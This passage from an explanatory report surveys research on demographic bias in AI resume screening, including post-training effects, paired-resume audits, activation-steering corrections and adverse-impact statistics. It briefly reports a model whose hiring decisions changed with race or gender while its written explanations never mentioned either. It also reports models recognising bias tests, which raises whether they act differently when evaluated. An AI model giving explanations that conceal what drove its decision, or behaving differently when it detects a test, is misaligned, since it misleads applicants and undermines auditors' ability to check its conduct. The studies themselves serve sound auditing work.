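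Word counts in the post-training data do not explain the move toward women. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and its mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues thought neither fact was enough to explain the change. Thaler and colleagues suggested another explanation for the older model. Male terms outnumbered female ones in both the preferred and the rejected answers, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Training a model to favor the preferred answers over the rejected ones could therefore push it toward mentioning women, even though most of the examples mention men. This cannot be the whole explanation for OLMo 3, because its largest increase came before any training on answer pairs.

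*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favored text that agreed with stereotypes about gender and profession. Some had an average bias score near zero only because these opposing preferences canceled out.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), an early test of decisions rather than stories, also found preferences contrary to older stereotypes. It reported that Claude 2, a post-trained model from Anthropic, favored women and people who were not White in some decision scenarios, but disfavored people over 60. Such a test cannot show whether post-training created these preferences unless it also includes the base model.

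### The same models before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026; not the Thaler who studied OLMo's training text) made that comparison for hiring. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models and nine base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment.

For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates, drawing their education, experience, grades and skills from distributions based mainly on US data about the job. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions of past work for every candidate, so a preference for machine-written résumés could not favor some candidates over others. In place of a name, each résumé had a short block stating the candidate's gender, race (Black or White) and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each résumé appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of these labels.

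Every model made 400 choices per occupation, or 70,800 in all. Each time it read the job requirements and two résumés, then answered "1" or "2". The two candidates had different qualifications as well as, in many cases, different demographics, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log(P(select i) / P(select j)) = β₁ΔFemale + β₂ΔBlack + β₃ΔDisabled + qualifications + order

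ΔFemale is 1 if candidate i is a woman and j is a man, −1 if i is a man and j is a woman, and 0 if they have the same gender. The other demographic terms work the same way. "Qualifications" stands for the weighted differences in education, experience, grades and skills, and "order" stands for any effect of which résumé came first.

Each β is a *log discrimination ratio*. For women, the instruction-tuned models' value was 0.119. Raising e to that power gives 1.13, so the models selected a woman 13% more often than an otherwise identical man. In 100 direct choices between such a pair, the woman would win about 53 and the man 47. The table gives the ratios for all three comparisons, along with a benchmark from experiments on human employers, where 1 means equal treatment:

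| Comparison | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| Black relative to White candidates | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The base models already leaned in the same directions as the instruction-tuned ones, but only slightly. They also weakly reflected the occupational associations found in text, with a preference for women that was close to zero in the occupations with the smallest share of women and about 5% in those with the largest. In the instruction-tuned models this pattern was weaker and no longer distinguishable from chance, although the difference between the two sets of models could also be due to chance. Post-training did make the advantage for women larger in better-paid occupations.

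To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families with their base models. Post-training increased the log ratio by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, and increased the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are high partly because the starting values were small.

There is another reason for caution about the word "amplified". The base models' choices had almost no relationship to anything on the résumés, including the qualifications. Post-training made the models respond far more to experience and education, as well as to demographics. The regression's coefficients make it possible to express each demographic effect as the amount of work experience that would have the same effect on selection:

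| Effect in the ten matched pairs | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for women | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Advantage for Black candidates | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Penalty for disabled candidates | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |

On this scale, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only a little, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the amplification may therefore come from models learning to compare candidates consistently instead of answering almost at random. The selection ratio still matters more to an applicant, because an employer would use the instruction-tuned model, which selects disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability.

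### Comparison with human employers

The human figures in the first table come from Lippens and colleagues' meta-analysis of 169 experiments, conducted between 2005 and 2020, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. The models discriminated by race in the opposite direction from those employers, penalized disability much less and favored women more.

The evidence that employers and instruction-tuned models lean in opposite directions on race is stronger than the evidence on how far apart they are. Wang, Shen and Thaler also cite a large experiment on Fortune 500 companies by Kline and colleagues, which implies a ratio of about 0.91 for Black applicants, much closer to equality than 0.68. Both ratios are below 1, while the instruction-tuned models' average is above 1.

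The models also had to pick one of two candidates whose race was stated outright, whereas employers in these experiments could reject or call back anyone and usually had to infer race from a name. Stating race seems to matter, because Claude 2's preferences by race were much smaller when it had only names to go on, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. A screening tool that reads ordinary résumés might therefore show a smaller advantage for Black applicants than the 8% measured here. The direction of such preferences has also changed between generations of models.

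### Credentials, missing information and disability

Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for patterns that could explain the preferences. One was that the instruction-tuned models rewarded some groups more than others for the same credentials. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the odds of selection by 21% for a White man without a disability and by 38% for a White woman without a disability. Black candidates also gained more from skills than White candidates did, and an extra year of experience helped both women and Black candidates slightly more.

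Candidates who reported a disability gained more from higher skills too, so smaller rewards for skill cannot explain the penalty against them. However, an extra year of experience counted slightly less for them.

Missing information also affected the models' choices differently by group. The résumés showed general skills only in job descriptions, so candidates with no work experience had none listed. When both candidates lacked experience, the disability penalty grew from 7% to 11%, and women's advantage fell from 15% to 10%. Black candidates' advantage fell slightly, but the change could be due to chance.

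Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when someone judges a person partly by beliefs about their group. Those beliefs tend to have more influence when there is little information about the individual. The models' choices resemble this pattern, but a learned association could produce the same choices without the model holding beliefs about disabled workers' productivity.

The researchers looked for a possible source of the disability penalty in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million examples concerned safety. The researchers used language models to sort these by whether they mentioned gender, race or disability, whether they dealt with how people in the group should be treated, and whether they supported the group's equal standing. Disability was underrepresented compared with gender and race.

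The researchers also changed one label on a résumé, for example from "no disability" to "disability", and measured how far the change moved the model's internal state toward choosing that candidate. Post-training shifted this effect in a more negative direction for disability than for gender or race.

### What the matched pairs establish

Each matched pair shares the same architecture and initial training, so the comparison is good evidence that post-training as a whole caused the change in hiring choices. It cannot show which step was responsible, because lessons about fairness, training on preferred answers and learning to follow the prompt all changed together. The comparison also does not directly cover the GPT and Gemini models in the study, whose base versions were not available, so attributing their preferences to post-training is an inference from the other families.

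The explanation based on Olmo 3's data is less certain. It rests on one family of models, and the smaller Olmo 3 model had the largest disability effect in the study. Thin coverage of disability could explain why disabled candidates did not gain the kind of advantage that women and Black candidates did. It is less clear why thin coverage would make the penalty larger. Some of that increase could come from the models answering more consistently. A direct test would be to retrain Olmo 3 with more examples about disability, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the hiring experiment.

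"Biased data in, biased model out" therefore only partly explains how these systems get their preferences. Bias reversal, described earlier, is one exception. A language model's training data also include the developer's attempts to correct bias, which can overshoot for one group and miss another. An employer cannot predict a model's hiring preferences from the stereotypes in its original training text, and test results for one version may no longer apply after the developer changes the post-training.

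## Unequal treatment: what paired-résumé tests find

Bias can mean unequal treatment. In this sense, a tool is biased if it would give two identical applications different results because the applicants belong to different groups. The invented tool that screened 1,000 applicants recommended 80% of the applicants in each group who would earn a strong rating and 20% of the others, but we can't tell from the counts in the table whether a group B applicant would have got a different result with a group A name on the same résumé. Finding out requires a paired-résumé test, which means changing only the name and running the tool again. Economists used this test on employers long before anyone used it on language models.

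### Fictitious applicants and real employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. One résumé of each quality had a typically Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a typically White name, such as Emily Walsh. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a Chicago survey did not link to the expected race. The four résumés sent to each employer differed, but they assigned the names at random, so the résumés with Black names and those with White names were equivalent on average.

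Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about the same advantage as eight more years of work experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for White names but by only 0.5 for Black names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Most employers treated the applicants alike, mainly because 83% of the advertisements led to no callbacks. About 8.4% of employers favored White names, and 3.5% favored Black names.

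Bertrand and Mullainathan listed several weaknesses of their method. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed a name or linked it to a race, and Black applicants with distinctive names may not be typical of Black applicants in general. The test also missed people who find work through friends and relatives.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger test, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

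Some companies favored men and others favored women, but these gaps canceled out, so men and women were equally likely to hear back on average. The gaps were similar across the outside providers that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some employers discriminated more than others.

### Embedding models and White names

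The test is easier to run on a model, because each request starts afresh and researchers can submit the same résumé under dozens of names. Wilson and Caliskan first published such a test in 2024 and summarize it in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). They put 80 first names on each of 554 résumés, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. Three embedding models then compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and the researchers selected the closest 10% for each job.

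Each test measured whether the résumés one model selected for one occupation favored one group by more than chance would explain. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In the tests comparing Black men's names with White men's names, the Black names never had an advantage.

The 85.1% figure measures how often the models favored White names, not by how much. With tens of thousands of comparisons per model, even a small difference in selection rates could be statistically significant. The race percentages are also hard to reconcile with the 27 tests Wilson and Caliskan report, because 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number.

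To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. Some of the White names' advantage may therefore have come from how common they were, although real applicants with rarer names would face the same disadvantage. The result is still a reason for caution about embedding models, but it does not carry over to newer language models that employers ask to judge applicants.

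### Fourteen language models, 24,024 pairs each

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline and colleagues' design to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. They showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the person should get a phone interview.

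If both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. Only *discordant pairs*, in which one candidate gets a yes and the other a no, affect it. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White name got a yes, c the number in which only the Black name did, and n the total number of pairs:

gap in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was therefore 100 × 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points in favor of White names. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is more lopsided than a series of coin tosses would be:

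χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the model had no preference. GPT-3.5-turbo's value is about 186.

The table shows six of the 14 models. A negative gap favors Black names:

| Model | Share of candidates given a yes | Only the White name got a yes | Only the Black name got a yes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
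| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant racial gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

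Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, which Gao's paper gives as 1.6 points. But the main estimate in Kline's published experiment is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are about equal. They would still affect applicants differently, because GPT-3.5-turbo rejected few candidates, about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with White names.

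Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. The differences went in both directions and nearly canceled out. Some may be random, because a model can answer the same request differently even on settings meant to prevent it. Others may be caused by particular names. Gao and colleagues' results cannot separate the two.

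### Realistic prompts and a correction inside the model

The prompt in that test was short and gave little information about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) also tested prompts more like those an employer might write. They changed the names on 111 real IT résumés and included an instruction not to discriminate in every prompt. With a simple prompt, the instruction seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview recommendations stayed below 2 points in the four open models they tested.

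Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about the same size.

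Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap seen with Meta's description. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could easily make either change without expecting it to affect how the model treats different groups.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the model's explanations for those résumés, so a recruiter checking the explanations for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

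Removing names did not end the unequal treatment either. The researchers added membership in a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the models from the inside. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers ran a model on simple texts that differed in the person's race and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, u, along which the model's internal state varied with race. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model later read a résumé, they changed every activation v as follows:

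v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the White average along this direction were 3 and the Black average 1, the correction would set every candidate's value to 2. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

The correction usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on the college affiliations, although it was based on texts in which race was explicit. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, though a college also indicates prestige and region. The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer using a commercial model through a website or an app cannot apply it.

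These experiments left out detailed job descriptions, which most employers would include, and covered only two races and two genders. The 12-point gap is the largest across many combinations of model and prompt, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap.

### A test that found no demographic gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a different result with newer models. They asked whether the form of the question could explain why earlier studies disagreed. A study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

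In each field, the researchers put 40 names on each of 12 profiles. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women's names against men's, for each field and type of question. About two of these would look significant by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, none was significant.

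In hiring, the rates of yes decisions for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error ruled out an average gap of more than about half a percentage point. Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. That difference is in the same direction as most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant after the correction.

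A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage rankings to check this. Their method measured a large gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. They also collected more hiring rankings, which ruled out a penalty for Black candidates of more than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. They decided to collect these after seeing the first results, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than a test planned from the start.

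A candidate's position in the list affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference did. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that position had the larger effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether models can recognize a bias test. When four candidates had identical profiles but different names, the models gave all four the same rank every time. Asked afterward what the request was for, the models described 89% of these lists as tests of fairness or bias. A test this obvious could miss a preference that affects ordinary decisions. But the ties alone do not show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also gave equal ranks to four candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood.

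To avoid the problem, the researchers made lists in which the four candidates had different qualifications and rotated the names across them. The ranking results above come from these lists, and the models described only 2% of them as fairness tests. Tests that present one candidate at a time also seem to avoid the problem, since the models described none of those requests as fairness tests.

### Why the results differ

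Newer models cannot fully explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found so little unequal treatment, because both they and Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B. That model favored Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' larger study, but its preference for them in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings was too small to distinguish from zero. A name is most likely to change a decision about a borderline candidate. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements, which probably produced many such candidates, while Vohra and Ravikiran's 12 profiles may have included few. Vohra and Ravikiran also used minimal prompts, so their result does not contradict the finding that details about a company can create a gap.

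Which group a model favors seems to vary with the model's age, but there is little evidence of a sharp change in 2024. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from before that year. Claude 2, released in 2023, already favored women and people who were not White in some decisions, as the previous section described. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. Some models therefore favored women while GPT-3.5-turbo still favored men.

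The same study shows that the result depends heavily on which outcome researchers measure. Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models what salary they would offer. Most models offered women less than men, even though they rated women as better qualified. The overall difference was less than three cents on the dollar.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) also found higher salary estimates for men. The study gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

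However, the two versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they answered as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they answered as a senior expert.

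These choices can change the conclusion about the same model. GPT-4o-mini favored women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' interview decisions. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, it estimated higher salaries for the male versions, but when they changed only the name, title and pronouns, they found no significant difference.

Researchers also differ in how they tell the model about an applicant's group. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated the group outright, which may produce larger preferences than names do, as the previous section explained. But a name can also suggest social class or age, and a test that uses names may miss a preference if the model does not link a name to the group.

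When a model compares candidates, their order can affect its choice. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb showed four open-weight models a stronger and a weaker résumé side by side. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested favored the first candidate, so testers cannot correct for order by assuming that it always favors the same position. They need to show the candidates in every order or rotate the groups evenly through the positions.

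Assigning names to résumés needs the same care. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, a flaw in the schedule put Black names on weaker applications more often than White names. Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the effect almost vanished when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

### What the test cannot show

A rating gap between two names does not show whether the model rewarded one or penalized the other. To find out, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé without a name. It reports that one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with none, while a Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either. Comparing only men's names with women's could have missed both effects.

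An average effect can also be a poor guide to how a model scores a particular applicant. Roy and colleagues added Indian surnames to their résumés, some associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes that the constitution protects, and found no significant overall effect. Yet one model scored the same résumé 55 for "Pooja Nadar", a surname from the protected group, and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". In another case, the name from the protected group scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the gaps may be chance variation, but an employer that scores each applicant once would still act on that score.

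None of these studies of language models tested a hiring product as employers use it. The researchers wrote the prompts and chose the résumés, whereas a vendor may remove names, use a detailed rubric or apply filters before the résumés reach a language model. A recruiter may also overrule the result. The studies can show that a model used in a product has a preference, but not how many applicants, if any, lose an interview because of it.

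Even a perfect paired-résumé test of the deployed tool would not measure the effect of differences in what real applicants put on their résumés. In the earlier hobby example, changing "John" to "Mary" would never alter a score, so the test would find no gap, yet the model recommended far fewer of the women than of the equally able men. To detect this difference, an employer has to compare how often the tool recommends real applicants from each group.

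## Adverse impact: unequal selection rates

Bias can also mean unequal results for real applicants. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends. Its *impact ratio* compares that rate with the rate of the group that did best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The women in the hobby example had a ratio of 0.25, although a paired-résumé test would have found no gap. A model can also treat one group worse and still have a ratio near 1. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo treated Black names worse, but it approved so many candidates that the impact ratio was about 0.98.

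*Adverse impact* is a substantial difference in selection rates, whatever its cause. It does not by itself make an employer liable for discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set a numerical threshold for a "substantial" difference in selection rates. A selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate usually indicates adverse impact. EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which federal agencies published in 1979 to explain the guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.50, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

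The invented tool that screened 1,000 applicants also fails, by a smaller margin:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Recommended | 300 | 152 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Recommending eight more applicants from group B, only 2% of the group's applicants, would raise its rate to 40% and its ratio to exactly 0.80, which passes. The agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" for focusing their attention on serious gaps, and denied that it permits discrimination of up to 20%.

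The ratio can also make a gap look small when a procedure rejects few people. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other White applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would still find adverse impact because the gap matters in practice and is based on nationwide statistics.

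The rule's official status is changing. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December that the EEOC had approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency had earlier projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027 and said it would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

### Gaps that could be due to chance

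With few applicants, a ratio below 0.80 may mean very little. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The EEOC document advises against finding adverse impact from such numbers alone, unless the gap continues over time.

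A significance test measures how easily chance could produce a gap. The usual one divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount such differences typically vary by chance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would be below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time.

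For the invented tool, the combined selection rate p is 0.452 and z is (0.38 − 0.50) / 0.032, or about −3.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the groups had 60 and 40 applicants instead of 600 and 400, and the tool recommended 30 of the 60 and 15 of the 40, the ratio would be almost the same but z would be only about −1.2.

The two tests can also disagree the other way. After the eight extra recommendations, the invented tool passes the four-fifths rule but still fails the significance test, with a z of about −3.1. When an employer makes many selections, the agencies may treat a gap like this as adverse impact if it is also large enough to matter in practice. Researchers who require a tool to fail both tests will not count this gap as adverse impact.

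### Selection rates in the pymetrics records

Outsiders can rarely calculate impact ratios for a tool in use, because vendors and employers hold the records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not block the findings. The records contain the game-based scores for the 4.2 million applications described earlier, which about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

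Across all positions combined, the selection rates pass the four-fifths rule:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion, also from combined data. But the guidelines call for a calculation for each job, and combined figures do not describe any single employer's hiring. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant.

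They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. The percentage refers to the 772 positions with enough data to test, of which 82 failed. Those 82 received 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted:

| Group | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
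|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mixes up two of these columns. It gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to affected positions, but 26% is the share of applications. The summary also claims that the tools "increase racial bias". The study could not test this because it had no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics.

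The share of applications is larger than the share of positions because the affected positions drew an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, more than twice the average for all the positions tested. Adverse impact may have been found in these positions partly because a gap of a given size in selection rates is easier to detect among many applicants than among few.

Testing hundreds of positions will also flag some by chance. To limit this, the researchers applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer. Seventeen positions showed it against women and one against men.

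If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected racial group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced to the next stage of hiring, though not necessarily to a job. The guidelines apply first to an employer's whole selection process for a job, but the researchers could see only the step that pymetrics controlled. Later steps could have narrowed or widened the gaps.

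About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so many positions had too little data to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think they undercounted both the affected applicants and the affected positions. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race did better or worse at the games than those who didn't. The records also extend well beyond the United States. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, and more than half listed none, so the study applies a US standard to many applications that US law may not cover.

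### How pooling hides gaps

An invented example shows how combining positions can make large gaps disappear. One tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

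Both positions fail the four-fifths rule and the significance test, with selection rates that disfavor White applicants at the warehouse and Black applicants for the finance job. The combined rates are equal because these gaps cancel out. The tool's preference for Black applicants at the warehouse does not help a Black applicant rejected for the finance job.

Stanford HAI uses a similar illustration, but gaps in opposite directions canceling out cannot explain most of what happened at pymetrics. Four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants. The combined ratio of 0.90 was also below 1, which suggests that most gaps were in the same direction. The ratio stayed above 0.80 mainly because the many positions with small gaps or none diluted the large ones.

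Combining similar jobs also hid adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by broad occupation, the ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.809, just above the 0.80 threshold, even though 16.7% of those positions showed adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering fell below the threshold, at 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten or fewer positions.

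Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single position. Suppose one job accepts 60% of every group and another accepts 30%. If 80 White and 20 Black people apply for the first, and 20 White and 80 Black people apply for the second, the combined rates are 54% for White applicants and 36% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, although each job accepted both groups at the same rate. For both reasons, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report a ratio for each position. They note that the sample calculation for New York City's required audits of hiring tools appears to pool the data.

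### Why models that passed a test gave unequal results

The pymetrics models did not use race or gender as inputs, and the company told customers it would "proactively debias" each of its algorithms (pymetrics, 2023). Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether it did so in a summer 2020 audit, reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of the eight authors, but the university researchers on the team kept control of the tests and results.

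After training a model for a job, pymetrics tested it on a separate reference group, usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their race and gender, with equal proportions from each demographic group. The company calculated impact ratios with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If any ratio was below 0.80, its data scientists searched for a different combination of game features. If no combination was both accurate enough and fair enough, they did not release a model.

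The auditors concluded that the code did what the company claimed. They tried to get a biased model through by tampering with the data on a client's employees, but the checks either caught the problem or produced a model that passed.

Some game features could still act as proxies for race or gender. In the data the auditors examined, men and women differed significantly on 19 of 64 game features. Comparing every pair of racial groups on every feature gave 640 comparisons, and the groups differed in 112 of them. The search for a better combination was meant to limit the effect of such features.

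However, it could do so only for the people in the reference group, who had applied to the vendor's earlier clients and had chosen to answer questions about their race and gender. Wilson and colleagues warned that this group might not represent the applicants for a particular job. Suppose a model recommends 60% of White players and 50% of Black players in the reference group, for a passing ratio of 0.83. If the White applicants for the actual job play a little more like the client's employees, so that 65% of them pass while the Black rate stays at 50%, the ratio falls to 0.77.

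This is the most likely explanation for the gaps, but nobody has confirmed it. Bommasani and colleagues did not identify which games or features were responsible. Some models may also have gone through different fairness checks, since pymetrics customized them for some clients and the auditors examined only seven completed projects.

The company's other safeguard was to recalculate the ratios each year from real applicants and replace any model that failed. The audit did not cover this step. The later study counts the affected positions over four years but does not report how many of those positions' models pymetrics replaced, so the safeguard may have worked in some cases, but only after the first applicants had been turned down.

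### Applicants rejected everywhere

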